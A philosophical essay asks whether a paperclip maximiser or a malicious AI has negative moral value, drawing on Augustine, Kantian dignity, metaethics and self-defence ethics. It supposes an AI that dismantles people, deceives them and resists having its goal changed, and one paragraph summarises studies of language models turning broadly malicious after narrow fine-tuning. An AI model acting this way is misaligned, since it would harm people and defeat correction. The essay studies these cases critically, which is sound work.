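The idea that badness can exist only in something good is much older than artificial intelligence. Augustine began as a Manichaean, believing that good and evil were two kinds of substance, in conflict because God and a Prince of Darkness were at war. He later adopted a view from Neoplatonist philosophers such as Plotinus, who thought that evil was a privation, or lack of goodness, rather than a substance or a property. On this view, disease is a lack of health and sin is a lack of virtue. Augustine could then say that God made everything and that everything God made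 is good, because evil isn't one of the things that exist.

Thomas Aquinas thought that a lack is evil only if the thing ought to have what it lacks. Blindness is bad in a person but not in a stone, because stones aren't supposed to see. It follows that nothing can be completely evil, since a defect has to be a defect in something. Augustine had already applied the same idea to the devil in *The City of God*, where he wrote that the devil's nature isn't evil insofar as it is a nature, and that perversion makes it evil. On this view, the devil's existence, intelligence and power are good, although he has turned away from what he ought to love.

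Pumo takes a similar view of the maximiser, calling badly misaligned goals "abstract parasites" because they can exist only within systems that would otherwise do good. Augustine likewise held that evil cannot exist without good, though good can exist without evil. Both views imply that even the worst agent has something in it worth saving, and explain why a great mind can go more badly wrong than a small one.

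But a parasite is as real as its host. Curing a tapeworm infection means removing the worm, whereas curing blindness, which is a lack, means restoring sight. Pumo thinks of a bad goal as something present in the mind, with a structure of its own. Pumo even thinks such parasites can exist in a social structure or an ecosystem without belonging to any individual, which would be a strange thing to say about an absence.

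The two views also disagree about whether an agent can have negative value. On the privation theory it can't, because a mind with no goodness left wouldn't exist. If the best possible mind had 100 units of goodness, privations could reduce it to 50 or to 1, but not to zero. The maximiser may do terrible harm to others, but on this theory it must still have some goodness of its own. Since it has intelligence and a rock doesn't, it even seems to be better in itself than a rock.

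The privation theory faces strong objections as a general account of evil. Pain seems to be more than a lack of pleasure, since someone under anaesthetic lacks pleasure without being in pain. A sadistic torturer lacks compassion, but he also wants his victims to suffer. Defenders have replied to both objections, but the malicious agent is at least a difficult case for them.

The paperclip maximiser is a much easier case because its fault, as the comparison with the librarian showed, is a lack of concern for anyone. Alfred Archer similarly proposes that evil people have eliminated moral concerns from their characters, but the maximiser never had any to eliminate. If concern for others was never part of what a maximiser is supposed to have, then by Aquinas's qualification its lack of concern may be no more of a defect than a stone's blindness. Augustine and Aquinas could say that God intended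 every rational creature to love the good. Without that belief, we would need some other reason to think that a mind ought to care about people.

### When the whole person is evil

Philosophers who write about evil people usually mean the very worst people, not everyone with a serious fault. They disagree about whether such people can have any good in them.

Daniel Haybron's *Consistency of character and the character of evil* contrasts two accounts of what makes a person evil. One is that they have a particular trait, such as cruelty, in an extreme form. The other, which Haybron prefers, is that they are consistently vicious, with no significant moral virtues and so no "good side". Evil people may still be clever or charming, since those aren't moral virtues.

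Haybron illustrates this with two fictional characters. Tony Soprano, the gangster in the television series *The Sopranos*, murders people but loves his daughter and sometimes regrets what he does. Chad, in the film *In the Company of Men*, courts a deaf woman purely to hurt her, and does nothing to suggest that he has any virtue. Haybron thinks that only Chad is evil, partly because decent people can be disappointed in Soprano, whereas nobody expects better of someone evil.

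Barry argues in *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil* that an evil person can have a good side. Hitler may have been kind to Eva Braun on a few occasions, and for the right reasons, but he would still be evil. Calder gives the similar example of Bob, who regularly tortures children for fun but also volunteers, with real compassion, at a home for the elderly. If an evil person can't have a good side, then Bob isn't evil, which is hard to accept.

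Haybron's view also seems to count some creatures as evil too easily. Barry, in *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis*, mentions Rousseau's description of people in a state of nature, who have neither virtues nor vices because they have no moral ideas. Rousseau didn't think their complete lack of moral virtue made them wicked. The maximiser may be in the same position, though it is much more dangerous.

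Barry thinks that extremely vicious traits are enough to make someone evil. A trait can be extreme because it moves a person strongly or because its object is very bad, and he thinks evil people have vices that are extreme in both ways. The malicious agent easily qualifies. The maximiser's drive is as strong as a drive can be, but paperclips aren't bad, so it is less clear that the maximiser has an extreme vice in Barry's sense. Barry does count callousness among the vices of Robert Alton Harris, a murderer he regards as evil, who ate his victims' hamburgers after shooting them. But he also describes Harris as relishing the hunt, and the maximiser takes no such pleasure in what it does.

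Barry holds that a slightly kind act doesn't improve an evil person's character overall, because the extreme vices "poison the well". The metaphor also supports Pumo's view that most of a bad agent's mind is worth saving. A litre of poison makes the whole well unsafe, and it would be absurd to call the well 99.9 percent good, but the water would still be worth filtering if we could. The two views are compatible because Barry is judging the character as it now is, whereas Pumo is talking about what the rest of the mind would be worth without the goal.

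*The Concept of Evil* gives an example in which we separate a person from a bad part of him even before anyone removes it. John can't help feeling pleasure when he sees other people in pain, but he doesn't want to feel it and is horrified by it. We should pity John, not condemn him. He differs from an ordinary sadist because the rest of his mind opposes his sadistic feelings. Nothing in the maximiser opposes its pursuit of paperclips. But if the rest of its mind consists only of skills and information, nothing there endorses that pursuit either, so we can't blame the whole mind in the way we might blame a sadist who is proud of himself.

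Phillip Cole suggests that talk of evil people divides the world into purely bad people and everyone else. He concludes that nobody is evil, since nobody is purely bad. *Evil, Monsters and Dualism* replies that we can use an extreme term and still make finer judgments about the many people between the extremes. Likewise, someone can call an agent evil without claiming that every part of it is bad.

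### Evil people who cannot act

On Luke Russell's account, someone is evil if they are strongly disposed to perform evil actions when nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressing them. He includes this restriction because of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most subjects obeyed a researcher who told them to give an innocent person potentially lethal electric shocks. If a readiness to do evil under any conditions were enough, most of us would be evil. The restriction doesn't exclude the maximiser, which would dismantle people without anybody pressing it to. However, philosophers generally agree that only a morally responsible agent can perform an evil action. If the maximiser isn't morally responsible, it is dangerous in the way a rattlesnake is, but not evil.

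An evil person who can't act seems to be a problem for this kind of definition. In *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, Barry discusses Stanley Benn's example of someone who is fully conscious but completely paralysed and unable to communicate. He spends his life hating everyone around him and enjoying their misfortunes. He never does anything wrong and never could, but Benn thinks he is wicked. Haybron adds the example of a hateful coward who does no harm because he is terrified of divine punishment.

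Barry replies that both men still have a disposition to do evil. Paralysis and fear "mask" the disposition by preventing it from taking effect, but they don't remove it, and they certainly don't make either man a better person. Similarly, a crystal vase is fragile even in bubble wrap, and a poison is lethal even when someone has taken the antidote.

In Barry's version of Colin McGinn's passive sadist example, a sedated and restrained man watches endless images of torture with delight. If he would join in once freed, he is still disposed to torture, just as a fragile vase is still fragile when wrapped. The example is a problem for Barry only if the man would never do anything to prolong the suffering he enjoys, not even nod his head. Barry finds it hard to imagine a rational agent like that, because dispositions tend to come in clusters. Something that breaks when dropped will usually also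 break when hit with a hammer. But a sadist who was thoroughly law-abiding, or who wanted only to watch, doesn't seem impossible to imagine.

On Barry's account, sealing a malicious agent in a moon station wouldn't make it any less evil. The account may even imply that an agent can be evil while it has no evil feelings or desires. *The Concept of Evil* describes an evil woman who has lived for years on a deserted island. She has no victims and is so busy surviving that she no longer has such feelings or desires, though they would return at once if somebody arrived. She is still evil if a disposition to have them is enough, but not if evil people must have them regularly.

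This is a good account of how we use the word "evil", but it doesn't show that the woman makes the island worse. Like the misanthrope asleep in the woods, she does so only if a disposition can be bad in itself when it isn't being acted on.

### Would the agent survive losing its goal?

The maximiser might not survive having its goal replaced, even if the rest of its mind were saved. On Pumo's view, an agent is "the algorithm that moves it", not its consciousness or its body. That is why Pumo thinks controlling someone's mind is similar to murdering them, even if they are happy afterwards. By the same reasoning, replacing the maximiser's goal would destroy one agent and give its knowledge and abilities to another.

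Pumo could answer that an agent is defined by its potential for autonomy, not by what it is doing now. A slave lobotomised into contentment has lost something, because the slave's brain could have done much more. Removing a paperclip obsession would instead give the mind more to choose from. This is persuasive if the obsession was suppressing other interests, but less so if the mind never had any other goal, because then there is no suppressed agent to free.

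The maximiser would readily let someone destroy its hardware if a copy with the same goal took over, and it would resist having its goal changed even if its hardware survived. These choices would reflect how much the goal matters to it, but they don't prove that the goal makes it the same agent. A loving parent might also choose to die for a child without thinking that the child was the same person.

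People seem to treat moral character as especially important to identity. In one of five experiments in *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), participants read about a man who received a partial brain transplant after an accident. In different versions, he lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, his desires or his moral conscience, or had no lasting problem. Participants were least inclined to call him the same person when he had lost his conscience. In another experiment, participants considered pills that would each alter a single mental trait, and moral traits again mattered most.

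Strohminger and Nichols found a similar pattern in real patients in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They surveyed 248 family members of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour; Alzheimer's disease, which is better known for damaging memory; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity. Across the whole group, changes in moral traits best predicted whether a patient seemed like a different person, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

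These findings suggest that most people would consider a malicious agent to be somebody else without its malice. However, *Value Judgments and the True Self* (George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, 2014) found a tendency that suggests the opposite. Its three studies examined how people decide what someone is like "deep down". In the first, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed, and were more likely to say that the true self had emerged when the change was for the better. The second compared liberals and conservatives, and found that participants tended to see a true self in whatever behaviour their own values approved of. The third varied whether the behaviour came from a person's beliefs or feelings, and found that the effect wasn't simply due to people assuming that our feelings are more truly ours than our beliefs are.

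Someone with this tendency would see removing a bad goal as freeing the real agent. This closely resembles Pumo's picture of a parasite in an otherwise good mind, which is a reason to be careful with that picture. If people see a good self in almost anybody, and think it shares their own values, then their feeling that there must be something good beneath the maximiser's goal is weak evidence that there is. Both sets of studies also concern what people believe about human beings. They don't settle what makes an agent the same agent, and a mind that has only ever wanted paperclips may have no deeper self.

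Research on language models gives some evidence about whether bad dispositions can be separated from abilities in practice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as incorrect advice. They found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to misaligned characters, and could make the behaviour worse or better by strengthening or weakening these patterns. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified directions in a model's activity for traits including "evil". Suppressing such a trait after training could reduce the model's general ability, but one method of limiting it during training did much less damage.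 In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues reduced harmful responses by keeping a model's activity close to its usual helpful character, with little effect on its abilities. So some bad dispositions are partly separable from what a model can do. But these models had learned to imitate many characters, so they had a better one to return to, as the addict does and the maximiser perhaps does not.

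### How a bad part can leave a good whole

Even if the goal has negative value in itself, the agent as a whole may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sealed maximiser's goal is worth −20, its protective mechanisms and its control over the rest of the mind are worth 0, its knowledge is worth 25 and its enjoyment of life is worth 15. The total is

−20 + 0 + 25 + 15 = 20.

So the maximiser can contain something bad in itself even if its existence is good on balance. But if knowledge has no value without feeling, and the maximiser feels nothing, only the −20 remains, and the same goal gives the whole agent negative value.

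Pumo's view of bad goals as "negative multipliers" gives different results from the adding view. Suppose the rest of the mind would be worth 40 without the goal, and the goal multiplies this by −1. The agent is then worth −40, but it would be worth 40 if someone could remove the goal and leave the rest intact. Removing the goal therefore increases the agent's value by 80, compared with 20 on the adding view, so Pumo has a much stronger reason to want to save the rest.

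But if the parts multiply, there may be no fact about how much of the −40 belongs to each. Adding the goal to the rest of the mind lowers the value by 80, while adding the whole mind, including the goal, where there was none lowers it by 40. We can't divide the agent's value between its goal and its abilities, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width and how much from its height. So Pumo's claim that it is the value function itself that has negative value is about what we ought to change, not how much of the disvalue belongs to that part.

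Moore's principle of organic unities offers a third way to combine the parts. Moore distinguished two things we might mean by a whole's value. Its value "as a whole" is the part that comes only from the combination. Its value "on the whole" is that amount plus the values of the parts. If *g* is the value of the agent's goal, *r* the value of the rest of its mind and *c* the value of their combination, the agent is worth

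*g* + *r* + *c*

on the whole. With *g* at −20 and *r* at 40, this is negative whenever *c* is below −20.

We might think *c* is negative because there is something terrible about a great intellect that serves only a worthless aim. Many people feel this way about a brilliant chemist who devotes her life to improving nerve gas, partly because she is brilliant. But a combination that includes a bad part can also have positive value. A recovering alcoholic's craving is bad and her self-control is good, and her resistance to the craving may be better than self-control she never had to use.

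| Value of the combination (*c*) | Agent's value on the whole | Value without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| −50 | −30 | 40 |

In the last row, the goal accounts for only −20 of the agent's disvalue, and the agent would be worth 20 if it had no other disvalue. The other −50 belongs to the agent as a whole, not to the goal or the rest of the mind, because Moore held that a part keeps the same value in every whole. So Barry could be right that the agent is bad as it stands, even if Pumo is also right that most of its mind is good.

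## By whose standard are the goals bad?

Giving the paperclip goal a value of −20 assumes a particular standard of value. The maximiser has a different standard, by which people are bad because they use metal that could be made into paperclips. Suppose one future contains ten billion happy people and no paperclips, and another contains a vast number of paperclips and no people. We would prefer the first and the maximiser would prefer the second, and neither of us would be making a factual mistake. So "the maximiser's goal is bad" may seem to express only our own preference.

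### What realists and anti-realists can say

Moral realists think some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, we and the maximiser both have a ranking, but ours is much closer to the correct one. The maximiser can have a bad goal even if it has no false beliefs, just as a poisoner's goal is bad even if he knows murder is wrong.

Realists have a harder time explaining how we know that our ranking is the better one. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" when we have false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but not when we have bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about steel finds out when the bridge collapses, but a paperclip maximiser can achieve its goal without ever discovering that the goal is worthless. Realists can answer that we test moral beliefs by thinking about cases and looking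 for inconsistencies. But a mind with very different intuitions might reflect just as carefully and reach an equally consistent view that we would find appalling.

Anti-realists deny that such independent moral facts exist. On the simplest anti-realist view, calling a goal bad just means that it conflicts with what the speaker wants. The agent could then call our goals bad in the same sense, and saying that it has "negative moral value" would mean only that it opposes what we want.

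Yudkowsky (2008), in *Invisible Frameworks*, describes imaginary creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime. They correctly reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, which is true whatever anybody wants. But they are asking what is prime, while we are asking what is right, which for us involves things like health, happiness and knowledge. On this view, our question also has a correct answer, which the maximiser could work out and then ignore.

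Suppose that a drug in the water supply makes everyone want only paperclips. If "bad" means "opposed to whatever we want", the maximiser's goal is no longer bad. On Yudkowsky's account it is still bad, and now our goals are bad too. So an anti-realist can mean more by "negative moral value" than "opposed to what we currently want". However, Yudkowsky's account doesn't give the maximiser any reason to care, and a Pebblesorter could defend prime heaps in the same way.

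The blogger Roko, whose moral theory the essay criticises, objected that Yudkowsky was treating a theory as objective only if it would persuade every possible mind. No theory could pass that test, not even arithmetic, because someone could always write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. Another commenter similarly pointed out that a broken calculator doesn't disprove mathematics. So even if we couldn't persuade the maximiser to adopt our standard, it wouldn't follow that its standard is as good as ours.

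### Does every agent have to value agency?

Pumo hopes to avoid the symmetry by using agency as a standard that humans and very different minds could share. The maximiser needs options as much as anyone does, so perhaps its goal is bad by a standard it already accepts.

Roko had similarly proposed that we should value for their own sake the things most agents would want as means. Yudkowsky replied with the example of driving, which is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and much else. Someone who concluded that driving was good in itself, and drove around without a destination, would have forgotten why they wanted a car. Yudkowsky added that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't change its goals on learning that most agents find travel useful. Roko later conceded that caring about what is universal is itself a preference, which an agent could reject.

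One agent's options can also conflict with another's. A commenter, Marcello, pointed out that most agents would find it useful to destroy every agent with different goals. Someone replied that animals rarely try this with their own species because fighting takes so many resources, but a superintelligence might need few. Another critic, Carl, imagined one agent that wants to maximize suffering and another that wants to maximize pleasure. Each wants power for agents like itself, and would prefer less power in total if that helped its own side. Roko answered that he had meant only that each agent, considered in isolation, would want the same things.

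That answer isn't enough for Pumo, who needs agents to want options for everyone. Suppose peace would leave the maximiser with 40 options and everyone else with 100, while conquest would leave it with 90 and everyone else with none. Peace has the higher total, 140 to 90, but the maximiser's reasons for wanting options all favour conquest. Pumo could say that all agents are parts of one system, so the other 100 options also belong to the maximiser in a sense. But the maximiser could agree and still prefer the options that lead to paperclips.

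Judging goals by agency isn't neutral between people either. Pumo considers someone who wants to spend trillions of years as a medieval peasant in virtual reality, with no memory of any other life. Pumo would allow this, but would repeatedly interrupt the simulation to let the person reconsider, and then erase the memory of each interruption. Some people want to make a choice they can never revisit, such as a lifelong vow, and Pumo's standard would prevent that, even though the interruptions seem a sensible precaution.

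In the discussion under *On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)*, Pumo makes the more modest claim that the maximiser's values are an aggression against the possibility of universal cooperation. Agency might be a fair standard among agents willing to cooperate, even if some agents could reject it without being mistaken. The maximiser would then be bad by a standard that many kinds of minds could share, though not by its own.

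### From my freedom to everyone's

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that he could prove more than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument of his *Reason and Morality* (1978), which each agent is supposed to go through for itself:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I need them to achieve my purposes, whatever those are.
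2. So I must have freedom and well-being.
3. So others should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so all agents have the same right.

If the argument works, a maximiser that dismantles people is contradicting itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that the last step follows from the one before, but denied that an agent has to claim a right at all. In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Beyleveld explains the objection with two agents, Albert and Brenda. Each necessarily wants their own freedom, but it doesn't follow that Albert wants Brenda's. Albert can also want others to leave him alone without believing in any rule that requires them to. The maximiser would be in the same position, so it would have good reason to build defences but no reason to claim rights.

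Beyleveld defends Gewirth by arguing that Albert can't understand himself as the particular agent he is without understanding himself as *an* agent. If Albert must defend his freedom because of features he shares with every agent, the same features give him a reason to defend Brenda's. The maximiser can agree that it is one agent among many, but it protects its freedom because this leads to more paperclips, and Brenda's freedom usually doesn't. Beyleveld could say that the maximiser has then failed to understand what being an agent involves, but that would be a surprising failure in a mind that could predict everything Brenda does.

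Constitutivism, the project of basing ethics on the nature of action, also faces a more general objection. David Enoch asks us to imagine a "shmagent", which resembles an agent as closely as possible but lacks whatever features are supposed to commit agents to morality. If the maximiser were not a true agent, it could ask why it should want to be one. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection's force. These replies may save constitutivism in general, but they don't supply the missing step from Albert's freedom to Brenda's.

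Even a successful version of Gewirth's proof would show only that the maximiser violates the rights of the people it dismantles. We would need a further argument to show that the maximiser's existence makes the world worse.

### Would the same argument condemn a utilitarian?

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith observes that the paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian. A sufficiently powerful utilitarian who valued only pleasure would find the arrangement of matter that produces it most efficiently, often called hedonium, and fill the universe with it. Because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, the utilitarian would convert them into hedonium too, and like the maximiser, it would do so without hating anyone.

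Pumo's theory may have the same problem. In a footnote, Pumo writes that the system of all agents doesn't hate paperclips, but that paperclips consist of atoms it could use to create more possibilities. The same reasoning could apply to people, who also consist of atoms.

Pumo can reply that a universe full of options wouldn't repeat a single pattern, because copying simple agents adds so little agency. Pumo also holds that nobody who could act independently should serve merely as a tool. An agent that maximised options would therefore probably treat us much better than one that maximised pleasure. But Pumo accepts closing off some choices to open many more, so the theory seems to recommend replacing everyone alive with better-connected minds if that would raise the total enough.

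Whether the case against the maximiser also applies to these other agents depends on what we object to.

| Objection | Paperclip maximiser | Pleasure maximiser | Options maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants is worthless | Yes | No, if pleasure is good | No, if options are good |
| It would leave nobody else any options | Yes | Yes | No |
| It would replace people to get more of what it wants | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that increased total options |

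A hedonist who considers only the first objection could say that the pleasure maximiser makes the world better, even though it kills everyone. By Pumo's argument, the pleasure maximiser is bad for the same reason as the paperclip maximiser. Someone who objects mainly to the killing should worry about all three.

Carlsmith uses another example to consider the paperclips apart from the killing. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is buying paperclips with their own money and storing them in their back gardens. A tolerant society would have no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. He then imagines them becoming richer and more powerful by honest means, until most of the resources of the future go into paperclips, though everyone else has plenty left for their own projects. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from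 killing people and taking their property.

These people share the maximiser's taste but give some weight to what others want, which Carlsmith calls being nice. He thinks we should treat agents with strange goals in the same way, and even help them when we give up little by doing so, provided that what they want is meaningless rather than evil. If he is right, we differ from the maximiser in more than our favourite kind of stuff, because many of us care about what other agents want and it doesn't. This asymmetry doesn't depend on moral realism. But Carlsmith admits that his liberalism isn't a fully neutral standard, and the maximiser could recognise that we are nicer without counting that in our favour.

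### Human goals pushed to extremes

Human goals may also turn out badly when a very powerful agent pursues them. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value, if it works, isn't obviously limited to machines. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have similar bodies and ways of thinking to classical utilitarians, and the two groups agree about most everyday cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city before ending up in opposite places.

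If every small difference in values were disastrous, each of us would be as bad as a paperclip maximiser by everyone else's standards. You couldn't even trust your future self, whose values might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a much better future than a paperclip maximiser would.

The form of people's values may matter more than how similar they seem. Suppose someone can divide 100 units of resources between pleasure, *p*, and understanding, *u*. Ana scores the result as 1.1*p* + *u*, Ben as *p* + 1.1*u*, and Cara as *p* × *u*. If there is already some of each, all three want more of both. If Ana had complete control, she would spend everything on pleasure. Ben would score her future at 100 out of a possible 110, a loss of only about 9 percent. Cara would score it at 0 because it contains no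 understanding.

So Ben has little to fear from Ana, while Cara has as much to fear from her as from a paperclip maximiser. Yet Ana is an ordinary person who likes pleasure slightly more than understanding. It would be odd to say she has negative moral value because her goals, if she controlled the universe, would lead to a future that is worthless by Cara's standard. It is more reasonable to call a goal bad if it makes an agent willing to override everyone else, and Ana's preferences don't show whether she would do that.

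### Would a superintelligence keep such a goal?

Some philosophers doubt that a superintelligence would have such a bad goal for long. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, first notes that "maximise paperclips" is vague. It's unclear whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long, too flimsy to use, or simulated on a computer. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, an agent that destroys all the people and all the paper defeats its own purpose. Programmers couldn't answer all these questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

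It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal it already had, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Petersen suggests that an agent could look for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs without treating any of them as fixed. We do something similar when we work out what we really want.

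Petersen thinks coherence has to extend over time. Sharon Street's example is Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent would avoid this kind of conflict with itself by cooperating with its future selves.

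For software that can copy itself and swap memories, there is no sharp line between a future self and a successor. Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between its past self and its designers either, so the paperclip maximiser would see its goal as a continuation of theirs. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on an old boss at an office supply store, her goals grew out of other people's. The maximiser would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

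The move from successors to designers is doubtful. A woman may fully understand why her parents wanted her to become a dentist and still not want to be one. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee decency either. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Petersen gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. Five independent claims, each 80 percent likely, for example, have only about a 33 percent chance of all being true. He also concedes that if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn about its goal, and we would still be in serious trouble.

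Some moral realists argue that a mind clever enough to discover deep mathematical truths would also discover moral truths and act on them. But a maximiser might study moral philosophy only to deceive people more effectively. The argument requires that anyone who fully understands what is good will want it, and many realists don't believe that.

These arguments affect how much we should worry about building a maximiser, but they don't show what its moral value would be. That question makes sense as long as a pure maximiser is possible, just as Smart could ask about a universe with a single deluded sadist without expecting to find one. Petersen is inclined to suspect that no real mind could have so simple a goal, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. Even if he is right, malicious agents could still exist, and some people do want others to suffer.

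## What would negative value permit others to do to the agent?

Even if we agree on what makes an agent's goals bad, we still have to decide what we may do about the agent. Pumo would prefer to remove the bad part of a paperclip maximiser's mind and keep the rest. If that is impossible, Pumo thinks it is acceptable to lose the whole mind to protect beings that have much less agency but whose goals fit better with everyone else's.

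Most people would agree with this if the maximiser were about to turn them into paperclips. But they could agree without thinking the maximiser has negative value, because the ethics of self-defence supports the same conclusion.

### Defence against a threat that isn't to blame

In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) considers what you may do to someone who will otherwise kill you. Suppose a man who has long hated you chases you around a meadow in a truck, and you can survive only by blowing up the truck with an anti-tank gun. Nearly everyone thinks you may. Thomson thinks you may do so even if the driver is blameless because a villain has just injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. She even thinks that if a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff above you, you may shift your awning so that he falls onto the road instead of crushing you, although he isn't doing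 anything.

Thomson's explanation doesn't depend on how bad any of these people are. You have a right not to be killed by them, and each of them will violate it if you do nothing, even if it isn't his fault. Someone about to violate that right has no right against your killing him to prevent it. She thinks this also explains why a third party may step in to save you, and why the driver may not shoot back in self-defence.

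The maximiser didn't choose its goal, just as the drugged driver didn't choose the drug. The driver also has a normal self to return to, which makes killing him sadder but not wrong. On Thomson's account, you may destroy the maximiser if nothing else will save you, whatever the value of its existence.

Thomson's critics object that if people can violate rights without doing anything, then so can falling stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) suggests that Thomson could restrict her claim to moral agents. That would answer the objection, but it might also exclude a maximiser that can't respond to moral reasons. Shlomit Wallerstein avoids this difficulty by arguing that you may defend yourself against any threat that isn't positively justified, and that someone who has the bad luck to become a threat may not pass that bad luck on to you.

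In *Self-Defense Against Morally Innocent Threats*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan is stricter. He thinks people become liable to defensive force, so that using it doesn't wrong them, only if they are morally responsible for an unjustified threat. A careful driver whose well-kept car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian is responsible, because she chose to drive and knew that driving carries a small risk. The man falling from the cliff isn't responsible, and neither is a man whose phone someone has secretly rigged to set off a bomb.

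It is unclear which of these people the maximiser resembles. Michael Otsuka's test for responsibility is whether someone is of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger. The maximiser is in full control and knows exactly how dangerous it is, so its responsibility depends on whether a mind indifferent to moral reasons counts as sound. If it does, the maximiser is liable even though it never chose its goal, because it chooses how to pursue that goal.

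If the maximiser isn't liable, we could still destroy it as the lesser evil, much as many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. This justification requires the good we do to be much greater than the harm, which it easily is when the maximiser threatens billions of people. But people we harm for this reason keep their rights, and many philosophers think we owe them compensation. If the maximiser has rights, we might owe it something too, such as keeping a copy to restart if that ever became safe.

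Blamelessness also matters more when the stakes are lower. McMahan imagines a blameless attacker who is about to break your arm. You could escape unhurt by breaking both his arms, or break only one and suffer a broken finger. He finds it plausible that you should accept the broken finger, though not if the attacker were fully to blame. Similarly, if we could stop a maximiser by deleting it or confining it at some expense, its innocence would be a reason to bear the expense.

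### What negative value would add

None of these arguments applies to a powerless agent. Thomson says it would be wrong to kill even the hateful driver if threatening to shoot would be enough to stop him. An agent that can't affect anyone is a bystander, and she thinks that in ordinary life you may not kill a bystander even to save your own life.

Negative value would give us a reason to destroy an agent with very bad goals even when it threatens no one. Suppose a malicious agent is sealed and powerless beside a railway line, and a runaway trolley is heading harmlessly towards an empty field. You could pull a lever to send the trolley into the agent instead. Nobody needs saving, so the ethics of defence gives you no reason to pull it. But if the agent's existence is worth −20 and pulling the lever does no other harm, pulling it makes the world better by 20.

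Having a reason to destroy the agent doesn't make it permissible to do so. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Someone could likewise believe that the malicious agent makes the world worse but has rights that forbid destroying it. Negative value would permit destroying the agent only if the agent has no such rights or its disvalue is great enough to override them.

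Negative value might also change how we should feel afterwards. If you kill the drugged driver, you have done nothing wrong, but you have good reason to be sorry that he is dead. If the agent was worse than nothing, we could still regret losing what was good in it, even though it may seem that there is nothing to be sorry about. For example, an agent worth −20 overall might have 40 units of value from knowledge and happiness and 60 units of disvalue, and we could regret losing the 40.

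We might also regret failing to repair the agent. On Pumo's multiplying view, destroying the agent only removes its disvalue, while repairing it would also put its abilities to good use. Pumo therefore has reason to call destruction a trade-off. We would have nothing to regret only if the agent had nothing good in it and no prospect of repair.

### Dignity and forfeiture

Many Kantians hold that a person's dignity doesn't vary with their conduct. In *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, Formosa identifies what Kant called our humanity with the rational capacity for autonomous choice, which we must never treat as a mere means. People who use this capacity badly still have it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that we can't deny all respect even to a vicious man, though his deeds make him unworthy of it. He condemned quartering and other degrading punishments, but he thought the state should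 execute murderers. So dignity in Kant's sense rules out treating someone as vermin or raw material, but it doesn't guarantee their survival.

On this view, it doesn't matter that an agent never chose its goals. Nobody chooses the desires they start with, and dignity comes from the ability to choose, even if the agent chooses badly.

The maximiser may lack the capacity, though. On Formosa's Kantian account, a fully autonomous agent can see herself as an equal author of the moral law and govern herself by it, which depends on conscience and moral feeling as well as reason. A maximiser that can't grasp moral facts wouldn't qualify, however well it plans. A malicious agent that had a conscience and overrode it would come much closer. The agent with the worse goal could therefore have the stronger protection, because dignity doesn't depend on behaving well. Agents without dignity may still have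 other protections, as animals and infants do.

In *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory* (2006), Richard Dean instead reads Kant as saying that the humanity we must treat as an end is a good will, meaning a commitment to acting morally, and not just the capacity to choose. On this reading, neither the maximiser nor the malicious agent has the worth of an end in itself. We can seldom be sure that a person lacks a good will, which gives us a reason to be cautious. That reason would be weaker for an artificial mind whose goals we could inspect directly.

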